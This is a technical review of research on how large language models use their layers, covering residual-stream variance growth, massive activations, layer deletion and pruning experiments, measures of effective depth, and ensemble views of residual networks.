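Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, attribute the weak contribution of later blocks to pre-norm. Their argument uses a block's derivative, which describes how its output responds to a small change in its input. The residual path passes any change on unaltered, so its derivative is the identity. The attention and MLP modules add a second term, which the normalisation divides by the stream's standard deviation, $\sigma$. As the stream's variance grows, this term shrinks and the block's derivative gets closer to the identity.

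*When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) confirmed the growth in variance by comparing pre-norm models with 12 to 32 layers and otherwise identical settings. Deeper models had higher variance at the last layer, and their layers were less effective.

A block whose derivative is close to the identity can still make a large update. For example, a block that adds the same long vector to every state has exactly the identity as its derivative, but it can change the direction of the residual stream a lot.

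The theory also supports slower growth than Sun and colleagues claim. They state in their abstract that the variance grows exponentially, but their lemma only places it between linear and exponential. In the lemma's formula, each block multiplies the variance by about $1 + 1/\sigma$. Starting from a variance of 1 and ignoring constants, this gives about 250 at block 32 and 1,000 at block 64. Doubling the depth quadruples the variance, so the growth is quadratic.

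The paper uses exponential growth to derive a fixed upper limit on the derivative of the whole network, and infers from this limit that very deep blocks act almost like the identity. With quadratic growth, the bound on the derivative has no fixed limit. The modules' term in each block still shrinks, but only in inverse proportion to the block's number.

To slow the growth, Sun and colleagues propose LayerNorm Scaling, which multiplies the normalised input of the modules in block $l$ by $1/\sqrt{l}$. This halves the length of the inputs in block 4 and quarters it in block 16. With this change, the same formula gives roughly linear growth. In a model with 130 million parameters, the variance in the last block reached about 175 during ordinary training and about 25 with LayerNorm Scaling.

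The method also improved predictions. The table gives perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, for which lower is better:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Pre-norm | With LayerNorm Scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 million | 2.2 billion | 26.73 | 25.76 |
| 250 million | 3.9 billion | 21.92 | 20.35 |
| 350 million | 6.0 billion | 19.58 | 18.20 |
| 1 billion | 8.9 billion | 17.02 | 15.71 |

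In a separate experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens, the loss fell from 2.69 to 2.50, or from 14.7 to 12.2 in perplexity.

### Does variance growth explain the gains?

Two of the paper's comparisons suggest that controlling the variance isn't the main reason for the improvement. The first is with scaled initialisation, an older method that starts training with smaller weights in deeper models. It lowered perplexity to 26.04 in the 130-million-parameter model and 20.98 in the 250-million-parameter one. These reductions are 71 and 60 per cent of the gain from LayerNorm Scaling, even though the variance still grew during training.

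The second comparison is between scaling the modules' outputs and scaling their inputs. Multiplying the outputs by $1/\sqrt{l}$ limits what the modules add to the stream more directly, but it lowered perplexity only from 26.73 to 26.53, while multiplying the inputs lowered it to 25.76. Scaling the inputs also affects attention, because a head's scores are products of two vectors computed from the input. Multiplying the input by $1/\sqrt{l}$ therefore divides the scores by $l$, and the head spreads its attention more evenly unless its weights adjust.

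The gains also seem to depend on how the models were trained. In *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025) trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters. Compared with ordinary pre-norm, LayerNorm Scaling reduced the loss from 2.18 to 2.16 in the smaller model but not in the larger one, where the loss went from 1.96 to 1.97. Decoded predictions also approached the final answer earlier with LayerNorm Scaling, although it is meant to make later blocks contribute more.

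The amount of training may explain the disagreement. Sun and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter model on about 3 tokens per parameter, while Kapl and colleagues used about 235 for their 1.7-billion-parameter model. LayerNorm Scaling may mainly speed up early learning, though the studies also differ in architecture and data.

Much deeper models are another test of LayerNorm Scaling, since the problem should be worst there. *LayerRoPE* (2026), which proposes a competing method, reports that models with LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96 layers, while ordinary pre-norm models kept improving up to 256 and got worse only at 512. LayerNorm Scaling still broke down with depth when the researchers tuned the learning rate separately for each method. If growth of the stream were the only obstacle, LayerNorm Scaling should have kept working at greater depths than ordinary pre-norm. *LayerRoPE*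 widens the stream instead of damping it.

Training can change the role of later blocks even if the normalisation stays the same. Kapl and colleagues grew some of their pre-norm models during training by repeatedly inserting copies of existing blocks in the middle. On a task that involves tracking variables, an ordinary 1.7-billion-parameter model came close to its final accuracy by layer 18, whereas the grown models kept improving until the last layer. So pre-norm doesn't force later blocks to contribute little, though it may make that easier.

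Growth of the residual stream alone doesn't explain the measured profiles. If all updates had the same length, the angles between successive representations would shrink steadily as the stream grew. In Pythia, these angles are nearly constant across the middle layers, and in Llama 3.1 70B the relative size of the updates holds steady and then drops sharply. Training evidently adjusts the size and direction of the updates, so the architecture alone doesn't determine where the changes are large.

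### A few enormous states

In Pythia, the tokens whose hidden states stop changing direction early probably have hidden states with very large norms. The likely cause is massive activations, a few entries of the hidden state that grow to more than a thousand times their typical size, usually at the first token. According to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), these activations appear abruptly within one layer, and the hidden state's direction hardly changes afterwards.

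Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues linked these activations to the drop in entropy in the middle layers and found that the activations appear at the same depth whatever the input. In Pythia-410M they appear at layer 5, close to where the angles of the unusual tokens fall to zero. If a state is 1,000 times as long as normal, an update half the length of a normal state turns it by only 0.03°. The modules may therefore still be writing ordinary updates at these positions, even though the angles are near zero.

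Scaling up a whole vector has little effect on the next block, because normalisation removes the vector's length. According to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), a single entry can also become very large without changing the next block's computation much. This is only true once that entry dominates the vector. If (1, 1) becomes (1, 1000), the first entry after RMSNorm falls from 1 to 0.0014, so it has little effect on the next block. Further growth in the second entry then barely changes the vector's direction.

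Massive activations distort some averages much more than others. Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens, where the first token's state has length 5,000 and every other state has length 1. The average length is about 6. If every update has length 0.5, dividing the average update length by the average state length gives 0.08, while averaging the ratio token by token gives 0.5. An average of angles is distorted much less. If the states of 0.4 per cent of tokens don't turn and the rest turn by 26°, the average is still 25.9°.

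Massive activations also affect attention. When the first token's state vector becomes very long, many heads put most of their attention on that token, a pattern called an attention sink. These heads read almost nothing from it, so they add little to the stream. When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prevented the massive activation in Llama 3 8B, the share of heads with a sink fell from between 85 and 100 per cent to zero. In some other models, sinks remained even after the researchers removed the drop in entropy, so massive activations don't account for every sink.

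From these observations, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues divide the network into three phases. In roughly the first 20 per cent of the depth, attention mixes information widely between tokens. From 20 to 85 per cent, the long first state dominates, entropy is low and attention does little mixing. In the last 15 per cent, the states become more similar in length and entropy rises again. The lengths converge mostly because the other states get longer, starting at 40 to 60 per cent of the depth. The first token's state goes from over 1,000 times as long as the others to less than ten times. The rise in entropy, like the earlier drop, may therefore mostly reflect the states' relative lengths.

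The boundaries between the phases are approximate. In some models the first phase lasts only one layer, and Pythia-410M and Qwen2 7B develop their massive activations in more than one step.

### Where the first-and-last pattern fails

Liu and colleagues found similar angle profiles in Qwen-2.5 but not in OPT, a family of language models from Meta. On average, the last block of the OPT models didn't turn the state by a large angle. The two clusters of tokens also lay close together, although in OPT-13b the smaller one still held only about 1.3 per cent of the tokens. The researchers suspect that several blocks near the end of OPT jointly do what the last block does alone in other models. A large final turn is therefore common but not universal in pre-norm language models.

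Representations change differently with depth in post-norm models. Sun and colleagues trained two 130-million-parameter language models that differed only in their normalisation. The angle between neighbouring layers shrank with depth in the pre-norm model, while in the post-norm model the early layers were more alike than the later ones. This is good evidence that normalisation affects where representations change most. It also helps explain why BERT-Large, a post-norm encoder, lost more accuracy when they removed late layers than when they removed early ones.

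Vision transformers vary in where their representations change most. The DeiT-S models that Jiang and colleagues trained changed mostly in the early layers on CIFAR-10 but throughout the network on ImageNet. The residual stream can also grow in vision models. In a small vision transformer, Sun and colleagues saw the variance in deep blocks exceed 3,000. Scaling the modules' outputs kept the variance below about 150 and raised ImageNet accuracy from 67.9 to 68.8 per cent. Scaling their inputs instead, which works better in language models, lowered accuracy to 66.4 per cent.

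Several newer open-weight language models also change their representations only slightly in later layers. Sun and colleagues found that nearly half the layers of Qwen3-8B, released in 2025, had an angular distance below 0.2 from the preceding layer. They express the angle as a fraction of 180°, so 0.2 is 36°. Pythia's middle blocks, at 26°, would also fall below this threshold, so it isn't strict enough to show that a layer does almost nothing.

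In OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, also from 2025, every attention head has a learned way to put its weight on no token. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues still found massive activations at the first token, along with a drop in entropy, although this mechanism might be expected to make such activations unnecessary. Google's Gemma 7B reaches a similar imbalance differently. All its token states start out long, and the model shortens every state except the first, then lengthens them again near the end, so a plot of the first token's length alone would not show most of the change.

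Models with attention residuals have no single running total, so these profiles are harder to define for them.

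## Whether the layers that change most are the ones that matter

Researchers test whether a block matters by deleting it, swapping it with its neighbour, replacing it with a copy of another block, or running it in parallel with other blocks, then measuring how much worse the model performs. In many models, deleting a single middle block does little harm, and the middle blocks also change the hidden state's direction least. Several pruning methods therefore remove the blocks that change the state least. This works surprisingly well on multiple-choice questions about facts, but much less well on arithmetic, code and some text generation, partly because a small update late in the network can decide the next token.

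### Deleting and swapping single blocks

Write $F_l(h)$ for the update that block $l$ computes from a hidden state $h$. Two neighbouring blocks normally turn $h$ into

$$h + F_1(h) + F_2(h + F_1(h)).$$

Deleting the first block leaves $h + F_2(h)$. Swapping the two gives $h + F_2(h) + F_1(h + F_2(h))$. In both cases the second block receives an input it didn't get in training, but after a swap the first block still adds something. Both experiments measure total effects, including any compensation by later modules, so a small effect doesn't prove that the deleted block contributed little.

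*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports an early deletion test on a transformer in which only the first block was crucial. Deleting any other block barely raised perplexity. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted each block and swapped each neighbouring pair, one change at a time, in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, using a million tokens from The Pile. The altered models kept 72 to 95 per cent of the original prediction accuracy, and deeper models kept more.

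The ends of the network were the exception. Without its first block, a model spread its probability over many tokens. Swapping the last two blocks had the same effect in Pythia, but GPT-2 mostly kept its predictions. In the middle, swapping blocks did less damage than deleting them, so a block is still of some use when it runs out of order. Lad and colleagues think of the first block as an extension of the embedding. In Pythia, where attention and MLP run in parallel, the first MLP's output depends only on the current token, so it works much like a second lookup table.

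### Four proposed stages

Based on these results and other measurements, Lad and colleagues hypothesize that inference has four stages. In "detokenization", early blocks join pieces of words and names. In "feature engineering", which lasts until about the middle of the network, blocks gather information about the context but make little progress towards predicting the next token. In "prediction ensembling", blocks turn this information into candidate tokens. In "residual sharpening", the last blocks remove features that are no longer useful and adjust the model's confidence.

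Several observations fit this scheme. Early attention heads put more of their weight on the previous five tokens than later heads do. Logit-lens readings approach the final prediction mainly in the second half of the network. "Prediction neurons", MLP neurons that strongly raise the logits of a few tokens, appear around the midpoint and are most common at about 85 per cent of the depth. After that, neurons that suppress particular tokens outnumber them.

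The deletion experiments alone separate only the first and last blocks from the middle ones. The boundary between the second and third stages comes from the lens readings and neuron counts, which are averages over many tokens and don't show that a block performs only one function. Lad and colleagues describe the boundaries as fuzzy. "Sharpening" isn't always accurate either, since some Pythia models become less confident in their final blocks.

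In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) give a simpler description, "Guess-then-Refine". When they decoded the hidden states of several open models, they got mostly very common tokens from early layers and more tokens that fit the context from deeper ones. They interpret the common tokens as statistical guesses. But if an early state doesn't yet encode information along the output matrix's directions, decoding it might favour common tokens even if the model isn't guessing.

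### Reordering, copying and parallel blocks

Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, altered several consecutive blocks at once, mainly in Llama2-7B, which has 32 blocks, and BERT-Large, which has 24. They ran the first and last few blocks as usual and gradually lengthened the altered stretch in the middle. For Llama2, they measured performance on five benchmarks and rescaled each so that guessing scored 0 and the intact model scored 1. They didn't retrain Llama2, so its remaining blocks couldn't adapt.

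Running the middle blocks in random order did less harm than running them in reverse, and reversing them did less harm than skipping them. Replacing them all with copies of the centre block did by far the most harm, even though the hidden states after the middle blocks had high cosine similarity to one another. Sun, Pickett and colleagues conclude that the middle blocks share a representation space but perform different functions in it. The copying test probably exaggerates how different the functions are, because repeatedly adding a similar update pushes the state away from anything the later blocks received in training. Models such as the layer-sharing MobileLLM versions can run blocks repeatedly because they were trained to.

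In another test, the researchers gave all $M$ middle blocks the same input and averaged their outputs. This did less harm than skipping the blocks but more than reversing them. If each output includes the stream that the block received, as is standard, the average is

$$h + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} F_i(h).$$

Ten parallel blocks therefore add only a tenth of their combined update, which makes this test closer to skipping the blocks than it may seem. Feeding the average back through the same blocks three times worked much better, and the best number of repetitions grew roughly in proportion to $M$, as expected if repetition mainly restores the missing size. But the researchers tried repetition because some blocks may contribute only after others have added something. Adding the parallel updates without dividing by $M$ would help distinguish these explanations.

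Performance fell gradually on every benchmark in the parallel test except GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. In one example, the altered model set up the right calculation but gave 16.50 × 3 as 50.50. Mistral-7B behaved much like Llama2-7B, but Pythia-6.9B was less robust, especially to changes in layer order.

### From small changes to pruning

Two pruning studies use the size of the change to decide which blocks to remove. Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, define a score called Block Influence,

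$$\mathrm{BI}_l = 1 - \mathrm{mean}\,\cos(h_{l-1}, h_l),$$

where the mean is over the tokens of some sample text. They remove the blocks with the lowest scores. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, measure the angle across $n$ consecutive blocks,

$$d(l,n) = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\big(\cos(h_l, h_{l+n})\big),$$

at the last token of each sample, and remove the $n$ blocks across which the average angle is smallest.

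To get from a low score to the conclusion that the blocks are unimportant, one has to assume that:

1. the score captures how much the blocks change the state;
2. later blocks write nearly the same updates if their input has changed only a little;
3. a small change in the final state has little effect on the prediction;
4. blocks that one can remove singly can also go together;
5. the test of the pruned model would reveal any damage.

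Gromov and colleagues state the second assumption explicitly. Removing a block changes the input to every later block, so they expect pruning to work only where the state changes slowly, and to do more harm early in the network, because more blocks follow.

### What the scores leave out

Neither score measures changes in the residual stream's length. A block that doubles the stream's length without changing its direction has a Block Influence of zero. If we delete that block, the next block still receives the same input after normalisation, but its update is added to a stream half as long and so turns it about twice as far.

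An average also hides rare but large effects. A block that turns one token in a hundred by 90° and leaves the others unchanged has a Block Influence of 0.01, the same as a block that turns every token by 8°. Gromov and colleagues measure only the last token of each text, so they would miss changes at other positions, even if later attention modules use them.

The fourth assumption is also unreliable, because scores for single blocks don't simply add up. Two blocks that each turn the state by 14° may together turn it by 28°, or not at all if the second undoes the first. Gromov and colleagues solve this part of the problem by measuring the angle across the whole span of blocks. Men and colleagues rank blocks one at a time, and accuracy dropped suddenly when they removed one particular further block.

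*Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (2026) reports a 2026 finding by Kim and colleagues that the blocks that look redundant in Llama and Qwen models vary substantially with the calibration objective. Redundancy in this sense therefore isn't a fixed property of a trained network.

Still, Men and colleagues found that removing blocks with higher Block Influence tended to raise perplexity more. Block Influence gave the best results of the rankings they compared, closely followed by the size of the update relative to the new state. Removing the deepest blocks first also did well on multiple-choice questions but gave relatively poor perplexity.

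A block's score can also hide large differences between its modules. In Llama2-7B, removing the last block raised perplexity from 7.60 to 13.37 on 100 samples from books. Removing only its MLP raised it to 12.35, while removing only its attention module raised it to 7.65. Men and colleagues suggest that the last MLP is effectively part of the output classifier. The small effect of removing the attention module fits the redundancy He and colleagues (2026) reported in attention modules.

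*Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) found that removing particular heads one at a time barely changed accuracy. These heads put most of their attention on the start token, so they read little from the rest of the text. They were concentrated in the deeper blocks. In early blocks, attention to the start token was a less reliable sign that a head was redundant.

### Late blocks that decide the current token

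Csordás and colleagues tested the second and third assumptions in Llama 3.1 70B, the model in which they had found that updates shrink sharply, relative to the stream, around the middle. They skipped one block at a time and measured how much each later block's update changed:

$$\frac{\lVert \Delta h_l - \Delta \bar h_l \rVert}{\lVert \Delta h_l \rVert},$$

where $\Delta \bar h_l$ is the update of block $l$ after the skip. A value of 0 means that the later block added exactly the same vector as before, and a value of 1 means that the difference was as long as the original update. For each pair of blocks, they took the largest value over all tokens in ten GSM8K problems.

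Skipping a block in the first half of the model changed later updates a lot, but skipping one in the second half changed them much less. The later blocks therefore depend little on one another, as the second assumption requires. However, skipping a late block could change the output probabilities about as much as skipping an early one. So the third assumption fails in the second half of this model, where small updates can have large direct effects on the prediction. The earlier example, where two states only 0.8° apart lead to different predicted cities, shows how this is possible.

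The researchers took maxima, so these results describe the most affected token. A block might determine one token in a text and barely affect the rest. The finding is therefore compatible with deletion studies in which average accuracy hardly changes, but "equally important" doesn't apply to the average token.

In a second version of the experiment, Csordás and colleagues skipped the block only up to a random position in the text and measured the effect at later positions. Blocks in the second half now had almost no influence on later updates, apart from a few near the top, and much less influence on later predictions than first-half blocks. The architecture explains part of this decline, because a late block has few attention modules above it to carry its output to later positions. But that would make the influence fade gradually, and it dropped sharply near the middle of the network.

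The researchers infer that the first half gathers and combines information, while the second half mostly refines the prediction for the current token. In this test, the text stayed fixed after the skip. When a model writes its own text, each token it chooses becomes part of the input for the next one, so a late block that changes one token can change everything that follows, even if it has no influence on later positions when the text is fixed.

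### Multiple-choice scores after pruning

Gromov and colleagues pruned models from the Llama-2, Qwen, Mistral and Phi families and tested them on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. Accuracy stayed nearly flat at first, then fell abruptly to the level of guessing after they had removed about 45 to 55 per cent of the blocks in Llama-2 models, 35 per cent in Mistral 7B, 25 per cent in Phi-2 and 20 per cent in Qwen models. This is good evidence that a model can choose the right answers to many knowledge questions without a large share of its deeper blocks.

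Men and colleagues removed 9 of the 32 blocks from Llama2-7B. The table shows some of their results, along with those after they put small MLPs in place of the missing blocks and trained the model further:

| Test | Task | Full model | Pruned | Pruned and retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions with four options | 45.4 | 44.0 | 44.5 |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 71.6 | 74.7 | 72.4 |
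| HellaSwag | Choosing the most plausible of four endings | 71.3 | 53.0 | 54.8 |
| XSum | Writing a summary | 19.4 | 0.7 | 4.9 |

Averaged over 13 tests, the pruned model kept 86 per cent of the full model's score. This measure includes points a model would get by guessing. On HellaSwag, for example, the pruned model kept 74 per cent of the full model's score but only 61 per cent of its margin above the 25 per cent expected from random guessing.

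The contrast is even starker in a version of the model with compressed weights. After the same number of deletions, its perplexity had risen from 8 to 41, meaning it had become far worse at predicting text, but its MMLU accuracy had risen slightly, from 43.2 to 43.4 per cent. This can happen because a multiple-choice test compares only the listed options, so the correct answer can score highest even when the model would never have produced it.

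### Fine-tuning hides the damage

Gromov and colleagues followed most of their pruning with "healing", a short round of fine-tuning on 164 or 328 million tokens of web text. Without healing, the loss on web text rose towards the level of random guessing at about the same point where MMLU accuracy collapsed. The loss of healed models rose slowly and steadily, even past the point where their MMLU accuracy had fallen to chance. A low loss after fine-tuning therefore does not guarantee that the model has kept its knowledge.

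Healing also made the choice of which blocks to remove matter much less. Before this fine-tuning, a simple rule that removes the deepest blocks but keeps the last one quickly ruined Llama-2-70B's performance on question answering. Afterwards, the rule gave results similar to those of the angle-based method. A healed model's success is therefore weak evidence that the removed blocks had been doing little, because the remaining blocks may have learned to make up for them.

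The fine-tuning is unlikely to have taught the models many new facts. Llama 2 trained on more than 2 trillion tokens, and 328 million is less than 0.02 per cent of that. Gromov and colleagues argue that healing repairs the mismatch where the remaining blocks meet, but it doesn't always succeed. When Sun, Pickett and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B on science questions after skipping some blocks, the fine-tuning helped if they had skipped fewer than about 30 per cent of the blocks and hurt if they had skipped more.

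### Reasoning and writing

When Gromov and colleagues pruned Llama-2-70B, its scores on GSM8K and HellaSwag fell as soon as they removed any blocks, but its accuracy on a version of MMLU that asks for written reasoning stayed flat at first. They take this as initial evidence that deeper blocks matter more for reasoning than for recalling facts, and that generating many tokens does not by itself cause the drop. But asking for written reasoning had already lowered the unpruned model's MMLU accuracy from about 69 to 43 per cent. The written reasoning may have contributed little even before pruning, so this test was poorly suited to detecting damage to reasoning.

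Removing a single block can sharply lower a model's benchmark scores. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports such drops on GSM8K and on HumanEval+, a programming test, after removing certain blocks, whose depths differed between Qwen and Mistral models. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) found several such blocks in Qwen3-8B, including layers 6, 23 and 35. In the worst cases, GSM8K accuracy fell by more than 50 percentage points, whether the prompt contained one solved example or four.

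Small errors can add up when a model generates text. If a pruned model chose the same token as the original 95 per cent of the time, with independent errors, it would produce the same 20 tokens only 36 per cent of the time. Men and colleagues suspect that accumulated errors explain why pruning hurts generation more than multiple choice. Their evidence on generation comes mainly from XSum. They also say that scores on C3, a Chinese reading test, fell to nearly zero, but their table shows Llama2-7B's score falling only from 43.6 to 39.6.

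Length alone doesn't explain which tasks are harmed. XSum summaries stayed largely stable in the single-block tests. A summary can still be good with a few words changed, while one wrong digit makes a calculation wrong. The summaries did collapse when Men and colleagues removed nine blocks from Llama2-7B. Model size probably also matters, because removing a similar share of blocks from Llama2-13B lowered its XSum score only from 23.5 to 17.6.

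*The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) uses the same questions in both formats, so differences in subject or difficulty can't explain a gap between the two. It starts with questions the original model could answer both freely and by choosing from a list. After pruning, the model often failed to write the answer but still picked it from the options. For instance, if pruning moves "Paris" from first to fifth place in the whole vocabulary, the model will write something else, but "Paris" may still rank above "Lyon", "Nice" and "Lille".

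### Effective depth

Csordás and colleagues use the term "effective depth" for the part of a network that does more than refine the current prediction. If models built up complex answers step by step, harder problems should make more use of later blocks. To test this, the researchers computed a depth score,

$$d = \frac{\sum_l l\,e_l}{\sum_l e_l},$$

where $e_l$ measures how much skipping block $l$ affects later positions. If two blocks at depths 10 and 30 have equal effects, the score is 20. If the deeper one has three times the effect of the other, it is 25.

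The score didn't rise with the difficulty of competition maths problems, or with the number of facts a question required the model to combine. With only 20 examples at each level, the test could have missed a small increase. The researchers also replaced individual tokens' hidden states with an average state at different depths, to see how far into the network the prediction depended on them. In arithmetic problems, all the tokens stopped affecting the prediction around the middle of the network, and the later steps of a calculation didn't need more depth than the earlier ones.

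Larger models seem to spread a similar computation over more blocks. Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps to predict the hidden states of Qwen 2.5 14B from those of the 1.5B model, and the best matches were between blocks at the same relative depth. However, they compared only one pair of models, both from the same family. A linear map can also predict most of a hidden state while missing small differences that affect the model's prediction.

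*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* turns the idea into numbers for the Qwen-2.5 family. It uses three definitions: the depth at which updates switch from opposing the stream to reinforcing it, the depth at which the KL divergence between the logit lens and the final prediction falls below half its maximum, and the depth at which the overlap between their top five tokens first exceeds 0.3. On GSM8K, the instruction-tuned models gave the following values, as percentages of total depth:

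| Model | Blocks | Updates reinforce the stream | Divergence halves | Top-five overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28 | 75 | 82 | 86 |
| 7B | 28 | 75 | 93 | 96 |
| 14B | 48 | 69 | 88 | 96 |
| 32B | 64 | 73 | 92 | 95 |

The paper concludes that the share of effective blocks stays roughly constant as models grow, and that models underuse their depth. But the size of the unused part depends heavily on the definition. For the 14B model, it is 31 per cent of the network by the first measure and 4 per cent by the last. A block that reinforces the residual stream may also determine the prediction, so none of these thresholds marks the point where blocks stop being useful.

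Training models to write long chains of reasoning didn't clearly increase their effective depth, and neither did harder problems. The paper acknowledges that the measures are unstable. For one 1.5B reasoning model, the divergence measure gave an effective depth of 7 per cent on GSM8K, 75 per cent on HellaSwag and 89 per cent on much harder competition problems.

Other results suggest that the use of depth varies more than these averages show. Gupta and colleagues found that the first token of a multi-token factual answer needed more depth than the rest, which makes sense because the first token often narrows down what can follow. Csordás and colleagues found an exception to their own pattern in Qwen 3 32B, which mostly processes each position independently until about block 40, where it starts to combine information across positions.

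Depth also helps overall. Csordás and colleagues compared 132 base models on a public leaderboard and found that deeper ones performed better, even after controlling for width. The comparison can't rule out other differences between the models, but it is a reason not to assume that blocks making small updates are wasted.

Training may determine whether a model adapts its depth to the problem. When Csordás and colleagues trained small models from scratch on arithmetic, later steps of a calculation used later blocks, although the researchers judged this from only a few examples. Fine-tuning a pretrained Llama model on similar problems had little effect. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) also found that adaptation depends on training, in GPT-2 and Pythia models fine-tuned to reason about relations. The models whose training preserved their general language ability started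 combining information earlier in the network, but they didn't reach plausible answers earlier on easier problems.

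## Whether layers average their errors or build on one another

Deeper language models tend to predict text better, even though most of their middle blocks change the hidden state only slightly. Researchers have three main explanations for what the extra blocks do. The first is composition, in which layers use the results of earlier layers. For example, one layer might identify "Eiffel Tower" as a landmark and a later one might retrieve its city. The second is smooth dynamics, in which the layers are small steps along a continuous path from the embedding to the answer, so more layers allow finer steps. The third is averaging, in which many layers estimate the same thing, each with its own error, and some of the errors cancel when the model adds the estimates.

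*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* sets out what one would expect to see in each case:

| | Effect of adding layers | Neighbouring updates | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composition | New steps that use earlier results | No general prediction | Depends on the structure of the data |
| Smooth dynamics | Smaller steps | Point in similar directions | Falls steeply with depth once training is complete |
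| Averaging | More estimates of the same thing | Mostly unrelated | Falls in inverse proportion to depth, down to a floor |

Under composition, easy inputs should also stop changing early, and a deep network should resemble a shallow one at the same block number. Liu and colleagues reject composition for most middle blocks because each of these blocks turns nearly all tokens by similar small angles, and the angles are smaller in deeper models. This evidence does not justify their conclusion. An angle measures how far a block moved the state, but not whether the block needed an earlier block's output to compute the move. The angles would also shrink if a deeper network spread the same chain of steps over more blocks.

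### Residual networks as collections of paths

The averaging account goes back to work on image recognition by Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*. They wrote out the output of a network with three modules in full:

$$y_3 = y_0 + f_1(y_0) + f_2\big(y_0 + f_1(y_0)\big) + f_3\big(y_0 + f_1(y_0) + f_2(y_0 + f_1(y_0))\big).$$

In a residual network with three modules, the input can go through or skip each module, which gives eight possible paths from input to output. A network with 54 modules has $2^{54}$ paths, about 18 quadrillion. Deleting a module removes half of its network's paths. An older design without residual connections has only one path, and deleting any layer breaks it.

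The experiments matched this account. On CIFAR-10, deleting any one layer of VGG, an older network, reduced its accuracy to chance. In a residual network with 54 modules, deleting one made no noticeable difference, except at the few modules that reduce the image's resolution. When the researchers deleted more modules or swapped their order, the error rose smoothly. They take this as a sign that the network behaves like an ensemble, because an ensemble's performance also changes smoothly with the number of members.

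After ten deletions the error was around 20 per cent, compared with about 6 per cent for the intact network. By then only one path in 1,024 was left. (The paper gives roughly one in a million, but $2^{44}/2^{54}$ is about one in a thousand.)

However, the paths are not separate predictors, because they all share the same 54 modules, and a nonlinear module that receives a sum doesn't produce a separate output for each part of it. Veit and colleagues themselves write that residual networks are not "strict ensembles". One would also expect a smooth rise in error under smooth dynamics, since leaving out one small step moves the endpoint only a little.

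They also measured which paths matter in training. Most paths in the network pass through around 27 modules, but almost all of the gradient, the signal that tells each weight how to change, came through paths of 5 to 17 modules, which make up 0.45 per cent of all paths. A network trained with only 23 randomly chosen modules active at a time, which mostly leaves paths of about this length, had an error of 5.96 per cent, against 6.10 per cent for ordinary training. So the network doesn't need its longest paths in training, but a path through 17 modules still leaves plenty of room for modules to build on one another.

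If depth mainly adds members to an ensemble, placing the same functions side by side should work about as well as stacking them. *Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) tested this on CIFAR-10 with networks of equal size. A 14-layer network with ten parallel functions in each module had an error of 6.42 per cent, compared with 6.61 and 6.37 per cent for two 110-layer networks. An 8-layer network with 23 parallel functions did worse, at 7.37 per cent. *On residual network depth* (2025) recounts that wide residual networks could outperform much deeper and thinner ones. On these tasks, width can replace most but not all of the depth. The comparison doesn't prove that the 110-layer networks work as ensembles, because two networks can reach the same accuracy in different ways.

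### How much averaging can achieve

Suppose $L$ layers estimate the same quantity. Their errors average zero and have variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two layers have correlation $\rho$. The square of the mean error contains $L$ squared terms and $L(L-1)$ cross terms, all divided by $L^2$. The expected squared error of the average is therefore

$$\frac{L\sigma^2 + L(L-1)\rho\sigma^2}{L^2} = \sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{L}\right).$$

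With a variance of 1, this gives:

| Layers | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.2 | Correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.216 | 0.804 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Adding layers reduces only the part of the error that the layers don't share. If the correlation between their errors is 0.2, going from 10 to 50 layers lowers the error by 0.064, and adding more layers can't bring it below 0.2.

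In the bias-diversity split, the bias is 1 in every row. At a correlation of 0.2, diversity is 0.72 with 10 layers and 0.784 with 50. Lowering the correlation to zero would raise the 10-layer model's diversity to 0.9 and cut its error to 0.1, a much larger gain than the 40 extra layers provide.

Kamigaito and colleagues claim that added layers help only if they are diverse, and Liu and colleagues claim that most layers are similar. Under the formula, both can be right, because layers can share a function while making different errors.

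A single prompt can't always distinguish this case from one where the layers have different functions. Suppose the mean contribution to two tokens' scores should be (1, 1), and two layers contribute (2, 0) and (0, 2). Bias and diversity are both 1 and the error is 0. Each layer may always contribute to only one of the scores, or both may be estimating (1, 1) and happen to have opposite errors on this prompt. Averaging each layer's contribution over many prompts would show which is true. The averages would stay at (2, 0) and (0, 2) if the layers have different functions, and would both approach (1, 1) if the layers are estimating the same values.

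Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention*, give a version of the formula that doesn't require equal variances or correlations. If $A_L$ is the layers' average squared error and $C_L$ the average product of two different layers' errors, the error of the mean is exactly

$$C_L + \frac{A_L - C_L}{L}.$$

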